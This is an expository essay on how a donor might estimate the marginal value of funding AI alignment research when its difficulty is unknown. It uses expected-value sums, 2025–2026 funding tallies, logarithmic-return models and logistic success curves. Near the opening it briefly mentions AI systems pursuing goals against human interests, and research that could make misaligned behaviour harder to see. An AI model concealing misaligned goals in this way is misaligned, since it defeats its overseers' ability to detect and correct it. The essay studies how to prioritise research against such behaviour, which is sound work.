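# The marginal value of alignment research funding when nobody knows how tractable the problem is

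## What the question asks and the terms it needs

Alignment research is the part of computer science that tries to make AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend. Its researchers design training methods, look inside models for signs of deception, and work out how people can supervise systems more capable than themselves. *Core views on AI safety* (2023), by Claude's developer, Anthropic, compares the problem to chess, where a grandmaster easily detects a novice's bad moves but a novice can hardly detect a grandmaster's. If an AI system far more competent than human experts pursued goals that conflict with human interests, the consequences could be dire.

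Philanthropists, governments and AI companies all fund alignment research. How much another dollar achieves depends on how hard the problem is, and informed opinions range from nearly solved to unsolvable.

Consider a donor with $10 million and three advisers. The first thinks AI developers will solve alignment anyway in the course of making their products work, and advises the donor to give elsewhere. The second thinks the outcome is open and more research could decide it, and recommends the gift. The third thinks nobody can solve the problem in time, and also advises giving elsewhere. The first and third advisers expect opposite outcomes but give the same advice, because the value of the gift depends on how much it changes the chance of success, and a high chance can be as hard to change as a low one.

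Real researchers hold views close to these. *No, alignment isn't solved* (2026), an article in the AI publication Transformer, reports that Adrià Garriga-Alonso quit an AI safety job because he saw "no point" in more speculative alignment work and expects current strategies to be enough. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the research group Redwood Research, describes the risk as "very elastic to how much people try". Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the field's founders, fears that researchers will not have time to learn from their mistakes before AI matches human abilities. Few people hold exactly the extreme views. David Dalrymple, a programme director at a British government research agency, cut his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction, assuming no further progress on alignment, from 40–50% to 5–8%. By his new estimate, all future alignment research combined could reduce that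 risk by at most 5 to 8 percentage points, which would still be a large reduction.

A donor who cannot tell which adviser is right can still compare gifts by their expected value, which is the sum of each possible result's value multiplied by its probability. The probabilities here are credences, meaning degrees of belief. As an invented example, suppose $10 million raises the chance of success by 0.02 percentage points if more research can decide the outcome, and changes nothing otherwise. A donor with a 35% credence that research can decide the outcome expects the gift to add 0.35 × 0.02 = 0.007 points. With a credence of 5%, the same gift adds an expected 0.001 points, a seventh as much.

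A donor may be unsure about a number within one description of the problem. For example, they may accept that research can determine the outcome but not know whether it will take 20,000 or 200,000 researcher-years. They may also be unsure which description is right. This second kind of uncertainty is called model uncertainty.

Two quantities make the advisers' descriptions precise. The difficulty of alignment, D, is the total effort needed to solve the problem, in dollars or person-years. The deadline is the date after which alignment work can no longer affect the outcome. If D is less than other people will spend before the deadline, the problem is *solved anyway*. If D is far more than anyone could spend by then, the problem is *out of reach*. If D is close enough to what others will spend for extra work to change the outcome, the problem is *within reach*. Research may also be *harmful*.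 *Ten Levels of AI Alignment Difficulty* (2023), an essay on how hard the problem might be, warns that work on a technique too weak to solve it may make AI systems more capable while concealing their misaligned behaviour. In that case the gift's contribution to the sum is negative.

### Marginal and average return

The marginal return on research is the extra chance of success, or extra value, that the next unit of spending buys. The average return is the result of all spending so far divided by the amount spent. A donor needs the marginal return because the donor can't change what has already been spent.

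A common shortcut, dividing the field's chance of success by the number of people in it, can overstate what a new researcher adds. Suppose that alignment has a 40% chance of going well with no dedicated researchers, a 47% chance with 500 and a 50% chance with 1,000. Dividing 50% by 1,000 gives 0.05 percentage points per researcher. But 40 of those 50 points would be there without the field, so researchers add only 10 points, an average of 0.01 each. Recent recruits add less than that average, because the first 500 researchers added 7 points and the next 500 only 3, or 0.006 each. The shortcut therefore overstates a recent recruit's contribution by a factor of about eight, and if returns keep falling, the 1,001st researcher adds even less.

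Returns fall in this way when people take the most promising projects first and later arrivals work on weaker ideas or duplicate what others are doing. But returns can also rise over some range, with each recruit adding more than the one before. One gifted researcher may have almost no chance of solving the problem alone, while an organisation of a hundred people with the same agenda may have a fair chance. In that range, the average understates the value of the next recruit. A donor who believes in such thresholds has to say where they lie. Even then, the belief alone does not justify the shortcut, because the shortcut also counts success that would have happened anyway.

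### Importance, tractability and neglectedness

Donors who compare unrelated problems often split the marginal return into three factors. Applied to alignment, with progress measured as a rise in the chance of success, they are:

| Factor | What it measures | Unit |
|---|---|---|
| Importance | the value of progress | value per percentage point of success |
| Tractability | how much progress a proportional increase in effort buys | percentage points per 1% more effort |
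| Neglectedness | how large a proportional increase one more dollar is | % more effort per extra dollar |

Multiplying importance, tractability and neglectedness gives the value per extra dollar, because the intermediate units cancel. Percentage points cancel between importance and tractability, and the percentage increase in effort cancels between tractability and neglectedness. In calculus, this factorisation is the chain rule, and neglectedness is inversely proportional to the effort already going in.

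For example, suppose the donor values a one-point rise in the chance of success at $10 billion, and 1% more effort raises that chance by 0.01 points. If the field spends $1 billion, a $10 million gift is a 1% increase and is worth $100 million, or $10 for each dollar given. If the field spends only $100 million, the same gift is a 10% increase and each dollar is worth about $100.

The comparison holds only if tractability is the same in both cases. Funding gaps can be very wide. *How we rank the world’s most pressing problems (and why)*, a guide from the careers charity 80,000 Hours, puts funding for work on factory farming at a thousandth of that for global health. But a field may be small because nobody has found anything useful to do in it, and then a large proportional increase in funding achieves little.

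Model uncertainty calls for more care because the factors can be correlated. Suppose two models are equally likely, with importance 10 and tractability 0 in one, and importance 2 and tractability 1 in the other. Multiplying within each model and then averaging gives 1. Averaging the factors first gives 6 × 0.5 = 3, which is three times the correct value. The donor therefore has to calculate the product under each adviser's view before weighting the results by credence.

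Tractability also differs from difficulty. A very hard problem can be tractable at the margin if earlier work has brought it close to a solution, and an easy one is no longer tractable in this sense once others have solved it.

### Two descriptions of difficulty

Discussions of difficulty still rely on two descriptions from 2023. One is a diagram that Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic, posted on Twitter. It shows possible difficulties along a line with five labels: trivial, steam engine, Apollo, P versus NP, and impossible. Apollo is the American programme that put people on the Moon. P versus NP is the open mathematical question, posed in 1971, of whether a computer can quickly solve every problem whose answers it can quickly check. *Ten Levels of AI Alignment Difficulty* reports that Olah, in the accompanying thread, saw research as a way to cover more and more of this line and made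 an argument about marginal value. He argued that, since nobody knows where the true difficulty lies, any method beyond the present frontier deserves support if it would otherwise go undeveloped and would reduce risk in some scenarios.

The labels do not quite measure effort. Dearnaley (2026), in *How Hard a Problem is Alignment?*, tried to estimate person-years for them and found that P versus NP probably needs far fewer than Apollo did. Dearnaley concludes that, beyond Apollo, the scale tracks how much a problem needs a new way of thinking, which more money and staff cannot simply supply. This matters more to the donor than the order of the labels. An Apollo-like problem calls for a budget, and Apollo's came to roughly $200 billion in current money. A problem like P versus NP may give almost no return on $10 million if few people can do the relevant work.

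*Ten Levels of AI Alignment Difficulty* uses techniques instead of Olah's analogies to describe how hard alignment might be. At level 2, training a model on people's ratings of its answers (reinforcement learning from human feedback) is enough. Level 4 requires ways to supervise AI on tasks that unaided humans cannot judge, level 6 requires tools that read a model's internal workings, and level 9 requires abandoning today's deep learning. At level 10, alignment is impossible. The essay placed the methods in use in 2023 between levels 2 and 3. The levels only rank difficulty, and the step from 7 to 8 may be many times larger than the step from 2 to 3, so a donor cannot use them to estimate what alignment would cost.

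The other description, from Anthropic, divides the range of difficulty from very easy to impossible into three scenarios. In the optimistic scenario, safety failures are very unlikely to cause a catastrophe, and techniques that existed in 2023 are largely sufficient. In the intermediate scenario, catastrophe is plausible, and preventing it takes a substantial but achievable scientific and engineering effort. In the pessimistic scenario, safety is "an essentially unsolvable problem", and nobody should develop or deploy very advanced AI.

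These correspond roughly to the three advisers, and Anthropic likewise expects research to have an outsized effect in the intermediate scenario. It still sees some value in research in the pessimistic scenario, where researchers can use the failure of safety techniques as evidence to persuade institutions to stop dangerous development. It also warns that a pessimistic world might look like an optimistic one until very powerful systems exist. The statement is a company's case for its own research programme, and its account of the scenarios gives no probabilities, so the donor still has to supply the credences.

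More recent writing in these terms has narrowed the range only a little. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), Evan Hubinger, who leads a team at Anthropic that stress-tests alignment methods, considers an Apollo level of difficulty still very possible and is somewhat sceptical that the problem is as hard as P versus NP. Dearnaley puts it above steam-engine safety and probably below Apollo, and still thinks researchers will very likely not finish in time. The donor therefore cannot judge which adviser is right from difficulty alone, because even a moderately hard problem will not be solved in time if the deadline comes soon enough.

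### Money and people in 2026

Neglectedness is the one factor a donor can partly look up. The widest tally of philanthropy is the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), which Manifund, a small grantmaking platform, last updated on 1 November.

| Funder | 2025 | 2026, expected | What the 2026 figure covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409m | $1bn | AI safety and related catastrophic risks |
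| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250m | AI model safety, biological and cyber defence, effects on young people |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60m | $200m | mostly money it directs for other donors |
| Macroscopic | $30m | $100m | an upper limit for all its causes, including animal welfare |
| Astralis Foundation | not given | $100m | safety and governance work, mainly in Asia and Europe |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35m | $64m | its main grant round, mostly for AI risk |
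| Seven smaller funders | $32m | $138m | varied |

The rows add up to about $570 million for 2025 and $1.85 billion for 2026. Both totals include some money twice, because several of these funders give to one another. Many of the 2026 entries are targets or estimates. More than half of the 2026 total comes from Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, whose main backers are Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz.

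Even that one funder's figure changes with the definition. Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) counts only technical AI safety, security, and the training and support of new people, and gives $168 million for 2024, $351 million for 2025 and more than $1 billion for 2026. In *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* (lukeprog, 2026), Luke Muehlhauser, who works on the funder's AI grants, used a broader category that includes policy and expected about $1 billion of AI grantmaking in 2026. None of these totals isolates alignment research. Some individual grants are clearly for alignment research, such as the $160 million that Coefficient Giving approved for Resolution, a new organisation under the researcher Geoffrey Irving.

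Government money is harder to separate out. The UK AI Security Institute runs the Alignment Project, a fund of more than £27 million, but Manifund lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and private foundations among the fund's backers and doesn't give each backer's contribution. In the United States, the defence research agency DARPA and the National Science Foundation run AI Forge, which offers universities awards of about $1.5 million for work on interpreting and controlling AI. The chipmaker Nvidia has promised British researchers computing time worth $250 million over five years, for AI security as well as safety.

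AI companies' spending on their own alignment teams may be the largest missing item. The available evidence concerns staff rather than budgets. In a Bloomberg opinion column, *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, Olson (2026) roughly estimated that the people focused on making AI safe might fit on one transatlantic flight, and likened investment in safety roles to a rounding error beside spending on more powerful systems.

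Other headcounts are larger because they include more kinds of work. A September 2025 tally of staff at AI safety organisations came to about 1,100 full-time equivalents, with about 600 in technical research and 500 in governance, policy and advocacy. In a comment on lukeprog's appeal, Marcus Abramovitch projected that this total would grow to about 1,400 by May 2026. A Coefficient Giving grantmaker replied that this was probably too low, since the underlying count missed company staff and academics who do relevant work under other labels. 80,000 Hours' *How AI could create the world's biggest problems* estimates that "only a few thousand people" work on the most important challenges from AI, which include misuse and concentration of power as well as alignment.

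Although incomplete, the philanthropic totals show how quickly neglectedness can change. The donor's $10 million would have added about 1.8% to the 2025 total but would add only about 0.5% to the 2026 total. If importance and tractability had stayed the same, each dollar would now buy less than a third of what it bought a year earlier. The true percentages are smaller in both years because these totals exclude company and government spending. Part of the growth pays for higher salaries and more computing power, so the amount of research has probably grown more slowly than the funding.

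## How unknown difficulty becomes a curve of expected returns

How much progress another $10 million produces depends on how hard the problem is, so funding totals alone can't show it. Owen Cotton-Barratt, then a researcher at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, proposed a way to calculate expected returns without knowing the difficulty. His method is for one-off problems, such as building an economical fusion reactor or writing down a concrete description of human values, where people can't estimate the effort required even to an order of magnitude. Giving every child a laptop is also hard, but planners can estimate its cost fairly well because it repeats a familiar task many times.

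### A threshold at an unknown height

The model assumes that researchers solve the problem completely once total effort reaches the difficulty, D, and that any smaller effort achieves nothing. The success curve plots the probability of a solution against total effort. If a donor knew D, this curve would be a single step from 0 to 1 at D. A donor who does not know D has to average the steps for all the values D might take, which gives a smoothly rising curve.

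The shape of that curve depends on the donor's credences about D. Cotton-Barratt considers a donor so unsure that no tenfold range of difficulty gets more than about 30% of the probability. On a logarithmic scale, these credences form a wide hump. Cotton-Barratt replaces the hump with a log-uniform prior, which is flat on that scale between x, the lowest plausible difficulty, and y, the highest. Every doubling of difficulty within that range therefore has the same probability.

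The success curve follows from the area of the box. Its width is ln y − ln x, which equals ln(y/x), where ln is the natural logarithm. Its area has to be 1, so its height is 1/ln(y/x). When total effort reaches z, it has covered the part of the box from ln x to ln z. Therefore:

Chance of success by effort z = ln(z/x) / ln(y/x)

Suppose D is spread evenly on a logarithmic scale between 1,000 and 1,000,000 person-years. That range spans three factors of ten, so the chance of success is one third at 10,000 person-years and two thirds at 100,000. Each doubling of effort adds about 10 percentage points, but doubling from 100,000 person-years takes 100 times as much work as doubling from 1,000. Economists call this pattern logarithmic returns.

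The marginal return is the slope of the curve. Since the slope of ln z is 1/z:

Marginal chance at effort z = 1 / (z ln(y/x))

In the example, one more person-year adds about 0.0014 percentage points at 10,000 person-years and a tenth of that at 100,000. The formula contains two of the three factors that donors use to compare causes. Neglectedness is 1/z, and tractability is 1/ln(y/x), which stays the same as effort grows. *Against neglectedness*, an essay on how 80,000 Hours ranks problems, objects that neglectedness counts heavily in the ranking with very little justification. In this model, the factor 1/z follows from the log-uniform prior, so giving weight to neglectedness is only as justified as that prior.

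### After effort without success

Those formulas describe beliefs before anyone starts work. If researchers have already spent z and would have recognised a solution, D must be greater than z. The donor then cuts off the part of the box below z and scales up the rest until its area is 1 again. The remaining width is ln(y/z), so:

Marginal chance after z without success = 1 / (z ln(y/z))

The lower limit x no longer matters. In the example, the first 10,000 person-years held a third of the probability, so once they have failed, every remaining difficulty becomes 1.5 times as likely. The marginal chance of success rises from 0.0014 to 0.0022 percentage points, but the chance of success by 100,000 person-years falls from two thirds to a half. This update treats failure as evidence about difficulty alone, although failure can also mean that researchers chose a bad approach. *Solving Problems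 of Unknown Difficulty* (Wu, 2026) includes both possibilities in a model of search.

Cotton-Barratt compares the box with a belief that starts from even less. Someone with no idea of the scale of a problem has no grounds for choosing x or y, and the only priors that favour no particular scale are power laws. Updating such a prior on z units of failure gives a Pareto distribution, in which the chance that D exceeds some larger total Z is (z/Z) raised to the power α. From this:

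Marginal chance after z without success = α/z

The shape parameter α sets how quickly the probability falls at extreme levels of difficulty. Both versions contain 1/z, and α replaces 1/ln(y/z). The choice between them depends partly on which number a donor can judge. Cotton-Barratt thinks most people can guess an upper limit on difficulty more sensibly than a shape parameter.

Because the box makes success certain by its upper limit y, the marginal chance rises sharply as effort approaches y. A Pareto belief has no upper limit, so it avoids this rise. Matching it to a box whose upper limit is 350 times the effort so far gives an α of 0.17. The next doubling of effort then has an 11% chance of success under the Pareto belief and 12% under the box. At 350 times present effort, success is certain under the box, but the Pareto belief still leaves a 37% chance that the problem is unsolved.

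### An example in person-years

Dearnaley's comparison of alignment with other large projects gives numbers for the box. Dearnaley estimates that alignment work to date has taken about 10,000 person-years, compared with 15,000 to 30,000 for steam-engine safety and about 3.5 million for rocketry up to the end of Apollo.

If alignment is no harder than rocketry, the solution takes at most 350 times the work already done. Another 1,000 person-years, roughly a year's work for the organisations in the September 2025 headcount, would raise the total done so far by 10%. The chance that this work completes the solution is ln(1.1)/ln(350), or 0.095/5.86, which is about 1.6%. If alignment is no harder than steam-engine safety at its most laborious, the solution takes at most 30,000 person-years, three times the work already done. The same 1,000 person-years then has a chance of ln(1.1)/ln(3), or about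 8.7%.

The two limits differ by a factor of more than 100, but the results differ by a factor of only about five because the limit enters through a logarithm. Using a single best guess for D can be misleading. With the higher limit, D averages about 600,000 person-years, and a donor who planned around that average would conclude that 11,000 person-years achieve no more than 10,000. The 1.6% comes entirely from the possibility that D is just above the amount of work already done.

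The inputs are very rough estimates that Dearnaley got by asking AI models. For past alignment work, one model estimated 5,300 to 8,700 person-years and another estimated 12,000 to 26,000, and Dearnaley found no clear reason for the gap. The figure of 10,000 is the geometric midpoint of a range from 3,600 to 27,000. Across that range, the chance that the next 1,000 person-years complete the solution changes as follows.

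| Person-years already done | Upper limit 30,000 | Upper limit 3.5 million |
|---|---|---|
| 3,600 | 11.6% | 3.6% |
| 10,000 | 8.7% | 1.6% |
| 27,000 | 34.5% | 0.7% |

The 34.5% is an artefact of the box's upper limit. The model treats success as certain by 30,000 person-years, so after 27,000 have failed, all the remaining probability falls in the last 3,000. Anyone who had watched 27,000 person-years fail would be less sure of that limit.

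The totals also count different kinds of work. About two thirds of the steam-engine total is boiler inspectors' labour, whereas the rocketry total covers nearly all the engineering, not only safety. A commenter on Dearnaley's post objected that a person-year of research now achieves far more than one in the 1800s. Dearnaley agreed, but replied that recent progress, the main basis for a separate guess that alignment is 10–20% done, already reflects modern productivity.

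If progress is proportional to effort, that guess puts D between 50,000 and 100,000 person-years, a much narrower range than the one in the box. The next 1,000 person-years then have no chance of completing the solution, and their value depends on how much other work follows before the deadline.

### The total at the deadline

Giving the next year of work a 1.6% chance of finishing alignment makes sense when the donor is asking whether a solution will arrive in time. The figure may seem absurd as a forecast for that year alone, because researchers can see that no solution is close. Cotton-Barratt raises the same problem for fusion, where another $100 today has almost no chance of producing a working reactor today.

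Let Z be the total effort that everyone else will have made by the deadline. Since others will solve the problem anyway if D is below Z, an extra unit of work changes the outcome only when D lies between Z and Z + 1. Its value is therefore the probability density at Z, as Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, assumes in making the marginal chance proportional to one over the total work done before the solution is needed. With the box updated on z units of past failure, this gives:

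Marginal chance before a deadline = 1 / (Z ln(y/z))

Dearnaley expects the field, growing at 20% a year, to have done 25,000 person-years of work five years from now, about two and a half times today's total. If the deadline falls then, an extra 1,000 person-years adds ln(26/25)/ln(350), or about 0.7 percentage points, to the chance of success under the rocketry limit. Using today's total would overstate this gain more than twofold. Under the steam-engine limit, the extra work adds 3.6 points, and others have an 83% chance of succeeding without it.

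With faster growth of 50% a year, the total in Dearnaley's calculation reaches about 40,000 person-years. That is enough to solve the problem under the steam-engine limit, so extra work adds nothing, but under the rocketry limit extra work adds 0.4 points. Under the narrow belief that D lies between 50,000 and 100,000, neither growth rate produces enough work in time, even with 1,000 more person-years. AI systems may also do much of the research before the deadline, which would make Z even larger.

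Assuming a person-year of research costs $250,000, the donor's $10 million buys 40 person-years. With 25,000 person-years expected by the deadline and the rocketry limit, the gift raises the chance of success by about 0.03 percentage points.

Nobody knows the total work, Z, either, so the donor has to average 1/Z over the possible values instead of dividing one by the average Z. If Z is equally likely to be 20,000 or 80,000, the average of 1/Z is 1/32,000, whereas one divided by the average Z is 1/50,000. Four fifths of the expected value comes from the case where Z is 20,000. Z tends to be smaller when the deadline is early, so early deadlines deserve more weight than their probability alone suggests.

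In 2015 Cotton-Barratt asked colleagues to compare AI arriving within 20 years with AI arriving in 20 to 70 years. Their median estimates were that early arrival was 0.22 times as likely, that current work was 1.5 times as relevant to it, and that the later problem would receive 10 times as much work in total. Multiplying these gives 3.3, so by these estimates extra work aimed at early arrival was worth about three times as much as extra work aimed at later arrival.

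A second calculation assumed that work attracts more work, so that 1% more effort now means 1% more at every later date. The early scenario then loses its advantage, because under logarithmic returns a 1% increase is worth the same whenever the deadline comes. Work for the later scenario came out about one and a half times as valuable. Individual answers varied enough to reverse either result, and expectations about AI have changed a lot since 2015. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* similarly argues that longer timelines leave time to build up resources and understanding. It still argues that direct work against an AI takeover is most valuable at the short end of a two-to-ten-year range.

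Some problems have no deadline, and there the benefit of extra research is an earlier solution. Cotton-Barratt works this out in a companion essay. If the world spends R a year on a problem, another dollar brings the solution forward by 1/R years. If spending grows at a steady rate and D follows the box, the chance of a solution is the same each year. Faster growth raises that yearly chance but dilutes the dollar sooner, and the two effects cancel. With B for the benefit of having the solution a year earlier and p for the chance of success by the time total spending reaches y, the result is approximately:

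Value of an extra dollar = pB / (R ln(y/z))

For fusion, Cotton-Barratt assumes spending of $5 billion a year, benefits of $1,000 billion a year and a 50% chance of success by 100 times present effort. On these assumptions, each extra dollar returns about $22. Alignment research can also bring benefits sooner if it makes useful AI systems trustworthy earlier, but a donor worried about catastrophe needs the version of the model with a deadline.

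### From one problem to a whole field

So far the logarithm has described a donor's ignorance about a single problem, but it can also describe actual progress in a field with many problems. A field might have 300 separate problems whose difficulties are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale from 1 to 1,000 person-years. If researchers put equal effort into each, they will have solved about 100 after 10 person-years per problem, 200 after 100, and all 300 after 1,000. Each problem still goes from unsolved to solved in a single step, but the field's total output rises with the logarithm of effort.

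The right description for alignment depends on what a solution would look like. Dearnaley expects a solution to resemble air safety, where engineers add precautions layer by layer, more than cryptography, where a single discovery can solve the problem. If that is right, the field's actual progress may be logarithmic, not just its expected progress.

*Part 4: The law of logarithmic returns* (Cotton-Barratt, 2015) predicts logarithmic returns for fields made up of many dissimilar problems, such as research, policy lobbying and industrial innovation. It cites supporting data on drug approvals, how costs fall with accumulated production, quality of life and past research progress.

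In 1978, the philosopher Nicholas Rescher proposed that returns to scientific research grow with the logarithm of effort. *Rescher's Principle of Decreasing Marginal Returns of Scientific Research* (Wagner-Döbler, 2001) tested this law on nineteenth-century mathematics and physics, measuring effort by the number of people working in each discipline and returns by the number of first-rate contributors. The law held except in the early phases of both disciplines, when returns seemed to follow the square root of effort. The relationship also fluctuated strongly.

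The exception matters for a field as young as alignment. Ten times as much effort cuts the marginal return to a tenth under a logarithmic law, but only to about a third under a square-root law. Under a square-root law, recent growth in funding would therefore have reduced the value of the next dollar less.

*Is Science Slowing Down?* (2018), an essay on the blog Slate Star Codex, discusses a related pattern in technology, using data that the economists Bloom, Jones, Van Reenen and Webb collected on several industries. Crop research grew 6- to 24-fold, depending on the measure, while soybean yields kept rising by about 1% a year. Clancy's *Science is getting harder* finds a similar trend in science, where the numbers of scientists and publications have risen substantially without a matching rise in major discoveries.

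These data are stronger evidence for diminishing returns than for logarithmic returns. Growth of 1% a year compounds, so yields measured in tonnes rise faster than the logarithm of effort. The returns look logarithmic only if each percentage improvement counts as one unit of progress. Alignment research has no agreed unit of progress, so the same research record could fit several curves.

The evidence from mathematics is weaker. Thomas Kwa (2022), in *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)*, argues that mathematicians prove a roughly constant share of open conjectures each year even though the number of mathematicians grows exponentially, which implies logarithmic returns. Hisano and Sornette (2012), in *On the distribution of time-to-proof of mathematical conjectures*, could not reject a constant proof rate of 1% a year. But they thought the data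 were too sparse, and the growth in the number of mathematicians too disruptive, to draw a meaningful conclusion.

If the yearly chance of a proof really were constant, it would also determine the Pareto parameter α. When total effort z grows by a fraction g each year and the yearly chance of a proof is λ, the chance per unit of effort is λ/(gz), so α equals λ/g. With λ at 1% and g at an assumed 2%, α is 0.5. A problem that has already received 10,000 person-years of work would then have about a 4.7% chance of being solved in the next 1,000, which is between the steam-engine and rocketry cases.

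### How widely tractability varies

Kwa uses logarithmic returns to argue that most problems differ less in tractability than people suppose. The baseline is a problem where doubling the effort gives a 10% chance of a solution. A problem ten times less tractable would gain 1% per doubling, so it would need ten doublings, or about 1,000 times the resources, to gain 10%. Kwa thinks most problems that are solvable in principle are more tractable than this. With 1,000 times the resources, for example, humanity would have far more than a 10% chance of starting a colony on Mars. A single doubling would almost certainly solve a problem ten times more tractable than the baseline, and large neglected problems that easy are rare. Most problems therefore lie within a factor of ten of the baseline, a 100-fold range, whereas the scales that 80,000 Hours uses allow 10,000-fold differences.

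The box gives a reason to believe this. A doubling would add only 1% if the box were 100 doublings wide, which would put its upper limit at about 10<sup>30</sup> times the effort so far. No realistic research problem could plausibly be that hard. In the alignment example, a doubling adds 12% under the rocketry limit and 63% under the steam-engine limit, both well inside Kwa's range. A donor who calls alignment 1,000 times less tractable than some other cause is therefore rejecting the box and should be able to explain why.

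Kwa names several good reasons to put a problem outside the 100-fold range. Returns may be closer to linear, as in clearing rubbish from a backyard, where each added worker removes about as much as the last. The laws of nature may rule out a solution, or nobody may have a plan of attack. Kwa quotes the mathematician Richard Hamming, who said that Bell Labs never worked on time travel or teleportation because "we do not have an attack". In the discussion below the essay, one reader reports that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded, sees no promising angle of attack on the core of alignment. Anyone who shares that view has a reason to put alignment outside the range, unlike someone who thinks current methods are working.

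Other readers question the assumption that tractability hardly changes with neglectedness. One asks whether Kwa assumes the conclusion by starting from this premise, and Kwa accepts that the result follows from it. Another reports looking for ways to fund adaptation to extreme heat and finding no organisation that could use the money. This objection is weaker for alignment now than when only a few dozen people worked on it.

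### Known costs, breakthroughs and impossible problems

The logarithmic curve represents ignorance about a problem's difficulty, so anything a donor knows about the problem's structure can change the curve's shape. For example, the donor may know the problem's minimum cost, which a commenter on Kwa's essay illustrates with a COVID-19 vaccine. When the disease appeared, nobody had spent anything on a vaccine, yet increasing funding from $1 million to $2 million would not have helped appreciably, because $2 million cannot deliver doses to billions of people. Increasing it from $100 billion to $200 billion would have helped appreciably.

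Cotton-Barratt treats this case as a predictable part added to an unknown part. If the predictable part requires effort M, the marginal return is zero until total effort z passes M, and then depends on z − M instead of z. Alignment may have a predictable part. Dearnaley expects a long final stage in which researchers roughly know what to do but must still painstakingly reduce failure rates. Suppose this stage is certain to take 50,000 person-years and the field will reach 60,000 by the deadline. If the uncertainty about the rest is unchanged, an extra person-year is worth six times what the simple formula gives, because only 10,000 person-years are left for the unknown part. If the field will reach only 40,000, an extra person-year is worth nothing.

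In the reverse case, researchers can always fall back on a slow method that is sure to work. If that method took 100,000 person-years, D could not exceed 100,000, and a large share of the probability would be at exactly that value. Returns would be roughly logarithmic at first and then jump as total effort approached 100,000 person-years.

Breakthroughs complicate the estimate in a different way, because some work matters much more than the rest. Cotton-Barratt warns that one sub-question can account for nearly all of a problem's difficulty, so answering the others helps very little. If alignment depends on a conceptual advance that only a few dozen people could make, the z in the formula should count only their work. The crucial part of the problem is then far more neglected than the field as a whole, but $10 million helps only if it frees those people from other work or trains more people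 like them.

Some projects are literally indivisible. Suppose a decisive experiment costs $1 billion and half an experiment is worthless. A gift of $10 million then matters only if it completes the sum. If other donors' giving is so uncertain that every shortfall up to $1 billion is equally likely, the gift has a 1% chance of doing so. The expected return is then proportional to the size of the gift, so marginal returns don't diminish. If the donor knows that the money is already there, or that the total will fall short even with the gift, the return is zero.

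Finally, a problem may be impossible, or impossible for now. Cotton-Barratt allows for this by writing tractability as θp/ln(y/z). Here p is the chance of ever succeeding, which is tiny for a perpetual-motion machine, and θ corrects for how far the present is from the range where success is plausible, so it is close to zero for sending people to other stars. Someone who thinks there is a 20% chance that alignment is impossible would cut the 1.6 points in the rocketry example to 1.3. The return is proportional to both p and θ, but it depends on the range of difficulty only through a logarithm. Raising the upper limit on difficulty from 100 to 10,000 times present effort therefore halves the return, while lowering the chance that a solution exists from 50% to 0.5% divides it by 100.

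## Which beliefs about tractability carry the expected value

The donor's three advisers disagree about whether extra research can change the outcome. In the simplest case, research is useful only if alignment is solvable, so its expected value is proportional to how likely the donor thinks that is. A donor who is 90% sure that nobody can solve the problem should still value a gift at a tenth of what it would be worth if alignment were certainly solvable.

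This rule doesn't distinguish a problem that needs more research from one that others will solve anyway. To tell them apart, the donor needs several models of how the chance of success depends on funding. The slope of a model's success curve is how much each extra dollar raises that chance. The donor multiplies this slope by their credence in the model, then adds the results across models to get the expected marginal return. A model in which success is likely therefore adds nothing to the return unless more funding would make success more likely.

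### Four models in one sum

Suppose the donor holds the credences below, where s is the slope when research can decide the outcome.

| Model | Credence | Slope | Credence × slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solved anyway | 30% | 0 | 0 |
| Within reach | 30% | s | 0.300s |
| Out of reach | 35% | s/50 | 0.007s |
| Harmful | 5% | −s | −0.050s |
| Total | 100% | | 0.257s |

The within-reach model accounts for about 98% of the positive part of the expected value, although the donor thinks the model is probably wrong. In the invented figures used earlier, a $10 million gift raises the chance of success by 0.02 percentage points if research can decide the outcome, and each percentage point is worth $10 billion. Overall, the gift is expected to add about 0.005 points, worth about $51 million.

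Optimistic models dominate the expected value of more funding when the optimism is about the effect of the next dollar, rather than about the outcome. The first adviser is the most optimistic about the outcome, but that adviser's model contributes nothing to the expected value. Almost all of it comes from the model of the second adviser, who is less sure of success but expects the next dollar to help more.

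The sum also shows which disagreements are worth the donor's time. Moving 10 points of credence from "within reach" to "solved anyway" cuts the total from 0.257s to 0.157s, and moving them to "out of reach" cuts it to 0.159s. The donor therefore gains little from settling whether alignment is "solved anyway" or "out of reach", and much more from a better estimate of the chance that it is "within reach". An error in the slopes could matter more than either of these shifts.

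### The logistic success curve

Sharp categories are convenient, but a donor may prefer to give each model a chance of success and work out the slope from that. Suppose researchers solve alignment if the quality of their work exceeds a threshold T. Quality has an average, m, which research raises, but luck can push it up or down. If luck follows a logistic distribution, a bell-shaped curve similar to the normal distribution, the chance of success is:

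p = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−k(m − T)</sup>)

The constant k is larger when luck matters less. The formula gives an S-shaped curve when plotted against m. Yudkowsky used the name "logistic success curve" in a 2017 dialogue about computer security, *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve*.

To find the slope, it helps to use the odds, p/(1 − p), which compare the chance of success with the chance of failure. Rearranging the formula gives:

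ln(p / (1 − p)) = k(m − T)

The logarithm of the odds therefore rises in a straight line as quality improves. Differentiating both sides with respect to m gives slope × (1/p + 1/(1 − p)) = k. The bracket equals 1/(p(1 − p)), so:

Slope = k p(1 − p)

The slope is greatest at p = 0.5, where it equals 0.25k. At both p = 0.01 and p = 0.99 it is 0.0099k, about 25 times smaller. The first and third advisers are at opposite ends of the curve, where it is nearly flat.

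A view that a donor considers unlikely can therefore account for most of the expected value. Suppose a donor has 10% credence that p is 0.5 and 90% credence that p is 0.01. The first view contributes 0.1 × 0.25k = 0.025k and the second contributes 0.9 × 0.0099k = 0.0089k, so the first accounts for about 74% of the total. A donor who averaged the two values of p first, weighted by credence, would get p = 0.059 and a slope of 0.056k, which overstates the true total of 0.034k by more than 60%.

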